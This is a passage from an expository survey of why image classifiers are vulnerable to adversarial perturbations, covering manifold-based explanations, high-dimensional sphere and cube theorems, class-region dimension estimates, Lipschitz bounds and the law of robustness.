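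The decision boundary stays close to the image manifold because of how training corrects errors. Suppose the boundary passes well above a region that contains images of both classes. Correcting the misclassified images pulls the boundary down, while the images already on the right side have little effect. Where the boundary passes below the manifold, corrections pull it up, so most corrections bring it closer. Shallow dents in the boundary are also easier to learn than a wall that winds between the classes, and they are enough to separate the classes if the logits change steeply in directions that lead off the manifold. An attacker can exploit that steepness. The perturbation looks like noise because the shortest path across the boundary has little to do with how the other class looks.

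Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. It dropped quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, as the theorems about random networks would predict, so clinging required the boundary to move less than in the small examples.

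Shamir and colleagues' main experiments compared attacks along the manifold with attacks off it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and then rebuilds it. Changing each of the k numbers slightly gives k directions along the manifold. They ran three versions of PGD, one without restrictions, one with every step projected off the manifold, and one with every step projected onto it. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance they reported at which the classifier's answer changed.

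| Dataset | Pixel values (n) | Manifold directions (k) | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 |

Perturbations restricted to stay off the manifold were barely longer than unrestricted ones, while those restricted to stay on it were 3.6 to 6.2 times longer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the on-manifold perturbations made visual sense. For example, the attack turned a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings.

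Much of this difference may come from the number of directions available. If a classifier were equally sensitive in every direction, confining an attack to k of n directions would make the required perturbation √(n/k) times longer. That factor is 7.0 for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet, while the measured factors are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. Only CIFAR-10 shows a preference for off-manifold directions beyond what the number of directions would explain.

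Shamir and colleagues also split ordinary perturbations into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. The on-manifold part produced 8% of the change in the logits on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, while manifold directions make up 2%, 4% and 2% of all directions in those datasets. Per direction, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were therefore about as sensitive along the manifold as off it, and the MNIST network was about four times as sensitive along it. Shamir and colleagues suggested that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can already handle that dataset.

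The on-manifold distances are also small in absolute terms. On ImageNet, a distance of 0.849 is a root-mean-square change of about half a pixel level on the 256-level scale, far too little for a person to see. Either the boundary is very close to the images along the manifold too, which the model does not predict, or the autoencoder's directions are not those of the real manifold. The second possibility is serious because the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, about 26 times the length of the unrestricted attack.

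In June 2021, soon after the model's release, Yannic Kilcher, who explains research papers in online videos, rejected it, proposed a rival model and shared code for replicating the experiments, according to the video description in Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Shamir and colleagues listed transfer as the main unsolved problem. They hoped the manifold's shape, which is the same for every network, would help explain it.

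### Two accounts of adversarial training

According to the dimpled model, adversarial training deepens the dents. The attacked images used in training keep their correct labels but lie on the far side of the old boundary, so training has to push the boundary out beyond them. Deeper dents need sharper turns between neighbouring images of different classes, which would explain why robust networks are harder to train and often less accurate. Once the boundary is further away in directions off the manifold, directions along the manifold matter relatively more, which may be why perturbations against robust networks look more like the target class.

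Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, had already proposed that adversarial training removes the tilt. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and used a generative model to estimate how far each attacked image was from the manifold. The attacked images stayed closer to the manifold when the network was adversarially trained, and the effect grew with the strength of the attack used in training. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could see the boundary directly, ordinary training tilted it along the low-variance direction and adversarial training straightened it.

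Both accounts predict perturbations that resemble the target class, so finding such perturbations doesn't favor either one. Their predictions differ further off the manifold. If adversarial training only deepens the dents, a somewhat longer step in the off-manifold direction that worked before should still fool the robust network. If the training removes the tilt, that direction should no longer lead to the boundary.

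Moving the decision boundary farther from the images everywhere may require a great deal of data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that training on adversarially perturbed images within a small distance of the training images is not enough to learn a robust boundary with realistic amounts of data. It also shows that nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid this problem.

### A theorem for data in a flat subspace

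Melamed and colleagues proved that trained networks can keep a nearby off-manifold boundary when the manifold is flat. They considered inputs with d values that all lie in a linear subspace, leaving ℓ directions perpendicular to the data. The network has m hidden ReLU units and a single output whose sign gives the class:

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i·x)

Each output weight u_i is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The first-layer weights w_i start as random numbers with variance 1/d and are then trained by gradient descent.

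Each training step changes w_i by a weighted sum of training inputs. All of these inputs lie in the subspace, so the sum does too. The part of w_i perpendicular to the subspace therefore never changes, however long training lasts and however many examples it uses. These leftover random weights have no effect on the data, but they affect any input that leaves the subspace. If k hidden units are active at an input x, the perpendicular part of the output's gradient has, with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), a length of at least

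√( kℓ / (2md) )

If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in their 216 main directions and half the hidden units were active, the bound on the gradient would be 0.48. If the gradient stayed that steep, a step of about 2 would reduce an output of 1 to zero, while a typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28.

A steep gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that the output's sign will flip, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that flips it. They added up the perpendicular weights of all units with negative output weights and subtracted those of all units with positive ones. Independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the units barely interfere with one another. Moving along this direction raises the input of every unit with a negative output weight and lowers the input of every unit with a positive one, until the output changes sign. The same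 direction works for every image in the subspace, except that it is reversed for images of the other class.

If ℓ is a fixed fraction of d, and a fixed fraction of the units are active with the required sign, the perturbation's length is at most a constant times N(x). When d is large, the perturbation is far shorter than the image for the images with the smallest margins, because training nearly stops once all outputs are correct by a comfortable margin.

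The second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d). For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with the same 216 directions, this condition limits the network to about eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof, and the gradient bound does not depend on it.

The theorem attributes tilting to a network's random initial weights rather than to overfitting. Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine never tilted along directions in which the data has no variance, because doing so could not improve its fit. A network starts with random weights in those directions, and training leaves them in place. The dimpled model, by contrast, holds that training builds up steep off-manifold gradients because they are useful.

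If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that the perpendicular gradient shrinks if the weights start smaller, or if training includes L2 regularisation, which reduces every weight by a constant factor at each step. They trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST images reduced to 32 directions. Smaller starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for off-subspace and unrestricted attacks, but barely changed it for attacks within the subspace.

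Whether the result extends to curved manifolds is an open problem. Images on a curved manifold can together span every direction. Training can then change every weight, and the central step of the proof fails.

### Errors that stay on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, checked where adversarial examples lie by building a dataset with a known manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. For each image produced by an ordinary PGD attack, they searched for the closest image their generator could make. They almost always got the original image back, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. But a random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to a manifold with so few dimensions, as with the dimpled model's measurements.

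Stutz and colleagues then attacked the generator's settings instead of the pixels, so that every attacked image was still a proper letter. They still found errors, though with more difficulty. They repeated the attack on handwritten characters and clothing, using generative models to approximate the manifold. Changes that fooled the classifier included removing the tail of an 8 and the collar of a pullover. A classifier can therefore misclassify images that stay on the manifold, and classifiers trained on concentric spheres make similar errors.

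This rules out an off-manifold account of all adversarial examples. Defenders of the off-manifold view can reply that the on-manifold cases are a separate problem, and Stutz and colleagues' own results support that reply. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, as one would expect if they find ordinary mistakes on unusual but valid images. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

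That last result counts against the conjecture that deep networks are vulnerable because they overfit, since more training data should reduce overfitting. It fits the subspace theorem better, because extra images in the subspace do not change the perpendicular weights.

More recent work uses better image generators to produce realistic errors. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, towards where two classes meet. It compares the resulting images with natural test errors, which researchers commonly attribute to misleading context, such as the background. Errors caused by misleading context need a different explanation from a boundary that runs close to the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) indirectly supports the nearby-boundary explanation for off-manifold errors. It reports that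 the regions a network assigns to its classes have far more dimensions than the human concepts they represent.

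## High-dimensional geometry, from concentric spheres to class regions

The exact distribution of natural images is unknown, so experiments on photographs cannot easily separate the effect of the data's shape from that of the network. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced the photographs with two spheres whose geometry they knew exactly. They suspected that a network with a very low error rate can still misclassify some point close to almost every input, simply because the inputs have many dimensions.

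### Two concentric spheres

Each input in this problem is a list of 500 numbers. Inputs of one class have an ℓ2 norm of 1 and inputs of the other a norm of 1.3, so the classes form two spheres with the same centre. The classes are equally common, and inputs are drawn uniformly from each sphere. A rule that compares the norm with 1.15 classifies every input correctly.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million different points. It then classified 20 million new points, half from each sphere, without error.

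"Adversarial Spheres" searched for adversarial examples with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original norm after every step. This keeps the point on its sphere, so any error the attack finds is an ordinary member of its class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

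A two-dimensional slice through the spheres can miss the errors. In a slice along random directions, the decision boundary was almost a perfect circle halfway between the classes, but the network misclassified the entire outer circle in a slice along two directions that the attack had found. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, and with exactly 100, the average distance to an error was about 0.7.

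### Why rare errors lie close to almost every point

If a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere is p, its errors cover a fraction 1 − p of the surface. These errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a spherical cap, the piece of the surface that a flat cut removes. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, which is related to the fact that a circle encloses more area than any other curve of the same length. Similar geometry is also used in arguments about how large a robust network must be.

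In high dimensions, even a small cap is close to almost every point on the sphere. The squares of the 500 coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√500, or 0.045. If the cap is centered on the north pole, nearly the whole surface therefore lies within 0.13 of the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of only 0.10. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering the same share would start at a height of 0.98, almost at the pole.

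The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Greater accuracy helps only slowly. At one error in ten million, the bound is 0.23, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the distance.

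Gilmer and colleagues compared this bound with 60 trained models. The models used three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. For every model that made enough errors for its error rate to be estimated, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum. On this dataset, therefore, the average distance can't increase much unless the model makes fewer errors.

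The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) pointed out that the threshold at 1.15 resists every attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15. Adversarial examples on the spheres are therefore avoidable. The remaining question is why trained networks make any errors on such a simple problem.

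### A network that is wrong in most directions

Gilmer and colleagues studied this with a network that suits the problem. It has one hidden layer, squares the value of each hidden unit and adds up the results. They showed that its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², which is about 0.59, and 1. A larger coefficient creates errors on the inner sphere, and a smaller one creates errors on the outer sphere.

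With an unlimited supply of training points, every coefficient ended up in the right range. With one million points, the network made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text reports 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption reports 394 and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹. The two counts may come from different training runs.

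A network can be accurate even when its coefficients are wrong. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so all 500 are out of range. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is about 0.8 and the network classifies the point correctly. For the sum to reach 1, three-quarters of the squared length would have to be in the coordinates with the larger coefficients. That is about eight standard deviations from the average, so random testing would almost certainly never find such a point. But an attacker can move a typical point that far with a step of only 0.26.

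Ordinary training can even create such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps while the average loss kept falling. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and it hardly changes when errors appear where random samples never fall.

### The same argument on MNIST

A sphere has the same variance in every direction, but a small number of directions account for most of the variance in MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues used this uneven variance to construct a set of errors far from most digits. They placed a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variance so that 1% of the images lay beyond it. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59.

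An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3 from the digits to the nearest error. The network that Madry and colleagues trained adversarially had an error rate of 1.4% but an estimated distance of 5.0. An error rate of about 1% therefore doesn't require errors to be as close to the digits as they are after ordinary training. A flat boundary across a direction of low variance came within 0.084 of the images on average while cutting off only 0.01% of them, much like the tilted boundaries of Tanay and Griffin.

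### A theorem that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a stronger result that holds even for a classifier that makes no errors on clean images. All possible images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 form a cube, which any classifier divides into one region per class. For a class whose region fills at most half the cube, let U be the class's maximum probability density. U is 1 if the class spreads evenly over the cube and grows as the class becomes more concentrated.

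A random image from this class is either misclassified already or lies within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The theorem as first printed has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used the proof to correct this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*.

The proof starts from the part of the cube outside the class's region, which fills at least half the cube. An isoperimetric inequality for cubes shows that nearly all of the cube lies within a short distance ε of any set that large. The remaining images are safe from attack, and their total volume is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the density of the class never exceeds U, the share of the class that is safe is at most U times this bound.

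If U is 1, at least 99.3% of the images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. This holds for any number of pixels, and a distance of 1 is small for CIFAR-10 images, whose cube has a diagonal of 55.4. Shafahi and colleagues also covered attacks that change only a few pixel values, by any amount. For an evenly spread class of CIFAR-10 size, at least 99% of the images are misclassified or can be made so by changing at most 128 of the 3,072 values. Their cube theorem is much weaker under the ℓ∞ norm, where the formula is the same as for the ℓ2 norm. A budget of 8/255 is far too small for that formula to guarantee anything.

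The theorem depends heavily on U. If a class uses only half the range of each pixel value, it fills 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The theorem's lower bound on the probability then stays below zero, and so guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 26. That is almost the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image, so a change that large could replace the picture altogether.

Shafahi and colleagues recognised this limitation and noted others. For instance, a classifier could output "don't know" on most of the cube, although an attacker could then push images into that region. If images lie exactly on a thin manifold, U is infinite. They suggested first adding a little random noise to each image, which makes U finite, but U is still enormous if the noise is faint.

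They also proved that more pixels do not in themselves make a problem harder to defend, extending to all classifiers what Tanay and Griffin had found for linear ones. If every pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced with a b × b block of identical pixels, the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b, and so does the image's norm. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, with each doubling of the image's width roughly doubling the perturbation they could withstand. Ordinary networks instead became far easier to attack on larger digits. Geometry cannot be the cause of that extra weakness, because a more robust classifier exists at every size.

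Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as CIFAR-10 images, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this mainly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class more widely and lowers U. They concluded that whether adversarial examples are inevitable depends on the data, the budget and the norm.

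### Natural classes fill very little of the space

The proofs rely on the fact that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that natural images could all be near the centre of their region, in which case the argument would not apply to them.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that a useful robust classifier is possible only if the data is concentrated in this way. To resist perturbations of size up to ε, an image must lie at least ε inside its class's region. If the region were a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the points at least 0.01 from the edge would make up only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume, and almost all images of a robustly classified class would have to lie there. They proved more generally that if a robust classifier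 exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a volume of at most C · e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore also required the sets holding the classes to stay more than 2ε apart, except for a small share of the images. A classifier that gives each set's label to everything within ε of that set is then robust.

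They also built an example on a sphere where the inevitability theorem does not apply. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a single point, and its density rises without limit towards that point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the first class's density is unbounded, the theorem does not guarantee adversarial examples, and a single flat cut separates the classes robustly. An attacker who can move points by at most 0.01 can change the label of only about a tenth of the concentrated class and almost none of the other.

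Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real classes are in three datasets: vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them. They drew a box around the images in each class, aligned with the directions of greatest variance, and calculated its volume V. They reported λ = −ln(V)/n, where n is the number of dimensions, so each dimension shrinks the volume by an average factor of e^(−λ). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. At 32 × 32, the box for an average class therefore fills about one part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube.

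At that concentration, the inevitability theorem gives no guarantee unless the root-mean-square change per pixel value is at least about half the full range. At 96 × 96 pixels, the required change is 96% of the range. Real attacks in the same study mostly needed changes of 1% or less.

The volumes are rough estimates, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had only a few hundred original images for many of the classes and made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. A box around these altered copies may miss much of the real variety in a class, though it also includes a lot of empty space. Still, the true volumes would have to be hundreds of orders of magnitude larger for the theorem to apply to perturbations that people cannot see.

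### Why larger images are still easier to attack

The same study found that vulnerability does increase with resolution, although the theorem cannot explain this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank each photograph to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side and trained separate networks at each size. They used four architectures, each with ordinary training and with three defences, and trained 192 networks in total. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

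From the smallest image size to the largest, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 for the most robust food classifiers and by more than 20 for the classifiers of AI-generated pictures. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation still grew, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.9 to 1.2 for the generated pictures, because the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest. The length of the images themselves grew about sixfold.

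These figures fall between the two cases of the linear argument, in which the distance to the boundary either stays the same or grows at the same rate as the image. The networks seem to have used some evidence that scales with the image and some that does not. Shrinking a photograph also removes fine detail, so the networks for small images had fewer faint patterns to learn. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not determine whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture causes the trend.

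They also examined targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. For classes of bounded density, they proved that choosing the target adds only a fixed amount to the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed, however many pixels the image has. If the target's region fills a thousandth of the cube, this extra length is about 1.5 by their proof. The theorem needs the same unrealistic assumption about density, but their experiments mostly supported it, with choosing the target increasing the length by a smaller proportion as the images grew. An image therefore seems to lie close to the region of every class, which suggests looking at the shape of those regions.

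### The dimension of a class region

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli defined a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. This region contains far more than photographs, since most possible images look like random noise.

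To sample a region, they started from an image with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then changed the pixels step by step in the direction that raised the class's log-probability, kept the values in range, and stopped once the probability passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times per class and estimated the dimension of the resulting set in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

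(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Three equal variances, with zero variance in every other direction, give 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two closest neighbours. In a high-dimensional space these two distances tend to be nearly equal, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so its results for class regions are lower bounds.

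| Network and images | Pixel values | Participation ratio of the class regions | Two-nearest-neighbours estimate | The same estimates for natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 and 20 |
| CLIP, images of CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 | about 10 and 21 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 | about 10 and 24 |
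| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not estimated | about 20 (participation ratio only) |

CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and its figures are also high, so the effect is not limited to networks trained on fixed labels. In a test with full-sized images, CLIP's region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

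Salvatore and colleagues argued that such a region fills so much of the space that every image must lie close to it. They illustrated this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with D pixel values. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random pixel values differ by 1/6 on average when squared, so each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own directions.

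With radii chosen to match the estimated volume of a standard network's region, they reported that the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. The remaining distance is about 7, whereas the attacks of Shamir and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network needed an average distance of 0.30. Extra dimensions bring a region closer in the model, but they fall far short of explaining distances as small as the real ones. A region's size and position also matter. For example, a ball of radius 0.001 has the full 3,072 dimensions, but almost every image is far from it.

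### Does starting from noise inflate the estimate?

The sampler starts from noise that varies equally in every direction. Because a finite sample is never perfectly even, N samples of this noise in D dimensions have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N) rather than D. For a million samples, this is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and 131,000 for ImageNet images. The standard networks scored about 3,060 and just over 130,000, almost the same as unaltered noise.

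A small change to the noise makes a standard network confident, and the sampler stops there, so the samples keep nearly all the variety of their starting points. The estimate therefore shows that the region passes close to almost every noise image. This is relevant to adversarial examples, but it is weak evidence about the region's shape near photographs. Salvatore and colleagues partly addressed this by starting from photographs. For the truck class, distances to the region were slightly shorter from photographs than from noise, and the two were closely correlated across networks. This supports the claim that the region is close to photographs, but it is not a separate estimate of the region's dimension.

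An earlier method reached a similar figure without starting from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) chose a random flat subspace through a training image of a different class and searched only within it for an image that the network assigned to the target class. In three-dimensional space, a line generally meets a plane but misses another line. Similarly, a region with more dimensions can be reached by a smaller subspace, so the smallest subspace that reliably reaches a region indicates how many dimensions the region has. By this measure, all ten class regions of a CIFAR-10 network had more than 3,000 dimensions, and the choice of starting images made no difference. Starting from noise is therefore not the only reason for the high figures.

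The comparison with people is less even, because the figures of 10 to 20 dimensions describe photographs in a dataset, not every image that a person would accept as a member of the class. A photograph of a cat with faint random noise added still shows a cat, and such noise can vary in all 3,072 directions, so the human region for "cat" is also full-dimensional in the strict sense. A fairer comparison would apply the same sampler to human judgements, but nobody can do that directly. Still, people do not see a cat in the noise images that a standard network confidently calls cats, so the network's region is certainly too large.

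### Does a lower dimension cause robustness?

If high-dimensional class regions cause adversarial vulnerability, robust networks should have lower-dimensional ones. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Both estimates of dimension were lower in networks with higher robust accuracy, and the lower-dimensional regions lay further from random noise. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet.

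Samples from the regions also began to look meaningful when the regions had low dimension. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and some of their samples were recognisable animals. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios were between 1,397 and 3,016, and all the samples looked like noise. But even in the most robust networks, the regions' main directions of variation overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than they would by chance.

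Part of the correlation may come from the fixed threshold of 0.9. Standard networks often give their answers a probability of 95% or more, but robust networks usually give 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly. The threshold therefore excludes most ordinary photographs for a robust network but includes most of them for a standard one. Setting the threshold to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the fall in dimension, if any, reflects this difference.

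The correlation could also arise because both quantities depend on how steeply the network's outputs change. Adversarial training makes the outputs change more slowly around the training images. If they also change more slowly around noise, the sampler must alter the noise much more to reach the threshold. Larger alterations towards the same class leave the samples more alike, which lowers their participation ratio. Low sensitivity would then produce both the robustness and the low dimension, without either causing the other. The correlation with distance from noise adds little independent support, since a robust network is by definition one whose classifications are hard to change.

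Other differences between networks give the opposite correlation. Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and common image distortions. Dimension also rose with the number of training images and the width of the network. Averaging several networks, however, raised accuracy and lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues measured resistance to distortions rather than to attacks, so their results do not strictly contradict the later ones, but they show that more reliable networks do not always have lower-dimensional regions.

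None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions. A direct test of the causal claim would be to train a network to do this without attacked images and then measure its robust accuracy.

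## Lipschitz constants and the size of the network

The Lipschitz constant is the usual measure of how sensitive a whole network is. If f(x) is the list of logits for an image x, the constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, measured in the ℓ2 norm. If L is small, a small perturbation cannot change the logits much. Researchers have therefore asked how large the constant is in real networks, and whether a network of ordinary size can keep it small while fitting its training data.

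### A bound built layer by layer

Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on L from the weights alone. Each linear or convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. Each layer can therefore multiply the size of a change to the image by at most its spectral norm, so L is at most the product of the spectral norms.

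Consider a network that takes two numbers as input and has three linear layers with ReLUs between them. Each layer multiplies each number by a separate factor.

| Layer | Factor for the first number | Factor for the second number | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Product | 6 | 1 | 24 |

By this bound, a change of length 0.1 in the input changes the output by at most 2.4. The true Lipschitz constant is only 6, because neither input number gets the largest stretch in every layer. The first layer triples the first number, but the second layer halves it before the third multiplies it by 4.

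For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues found Lipschitz bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones, which multiply to about 790,000. They warned that a large bound does not mean adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out, and suggested penalising the bounds during training.

Later estimates for AlexNet vary widely. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, obtained a product of 36 million from a different set of trained weights, and 5.5 million when they analysed neighbouring layers in pairs. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives about 2,500 for another trained copy, and nearly 10 trillion for GoogLeNet, a deeper ImageNet network. All of these figures are estimates of the Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux proved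 that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

### Why a large constant explains little

The product of spectral norms equals the true Lipschitz constant only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. The ReLUs in between can switch units on and off, but this does little to align these directions. Scaman and Virmaux showed that if the directions are random, the layers are wide, and each matrix has one dominant direction, the product is too large by a factor of about π for every layer of ReLUs. With five linear layers and four layers of ReLUs between them, the product is nearly 100 times too large.

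They also trained networks with only two inputs, where a grid search can find the true constant almost exactly. Going from four layers to ten raised the product bound almost 600-fold, from 33 to 19,248, while the constant found by grid search rose from 6.6 to 17.

Even the true constant can overstate how sensitive a network is near real images, because it is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, possibly far from any image. In a ten-layer MNIST network, Scaman and Virmaux found slopes of at most 38 at the dataset's images but a slope of 108 elsewhere. Slopes close to an image matter more to an attacker who can make only small changes to it. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) gives upper bounds on these local slopes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For small perturbations, the bounds are well below the product of spectral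 norms, and they approach it as the perturbations grow.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the constant ten times larger but leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, a margin of 1.3 with a slope of 2.6 puts the decision boundary 0.5 away, and so does a margin of 13 with a slope of 26. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore call the constant of the logits uninformative on its own.

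An image's robustness depends on its margin divided by the local slope, and a proven limit on the slope turns this ratio into a guarantee for that image. Comparing the slope with the margin also helps explain what happens during training. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) tracked the product of spectral norms while AlexNet learned CIFAR-10. The product kept growing, but it fell when divided by the margin. A growing Lipschitz constant may therefore simply mean that the network is producing larger logits.

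### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with too few parameters must have a large Lipschitz constant if it fits noisy training data closely. They considered n training examples with d input values each, and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters. Each function returns a single number, which should match a label between −1 and 1. The theorem has three main conditions:

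- **Isoperimetry.** The inputs come from a distribution on which smooth functions rarely stray from their average. A function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with a probability of at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Uniform distributions on spheres and suitably scaled normal distributions have this property. The theorem also covers mixtures of them, so each class can have its own distribution.
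- **Label noise.** The labels are partly random, so even the best possible prediction has an average squared error of σ², which is greater than zero.
- **Bounded parameters.** The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and their size is limited by a polynomial in n and d.

With high probability, every function in the family whose average squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least ε then has

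L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

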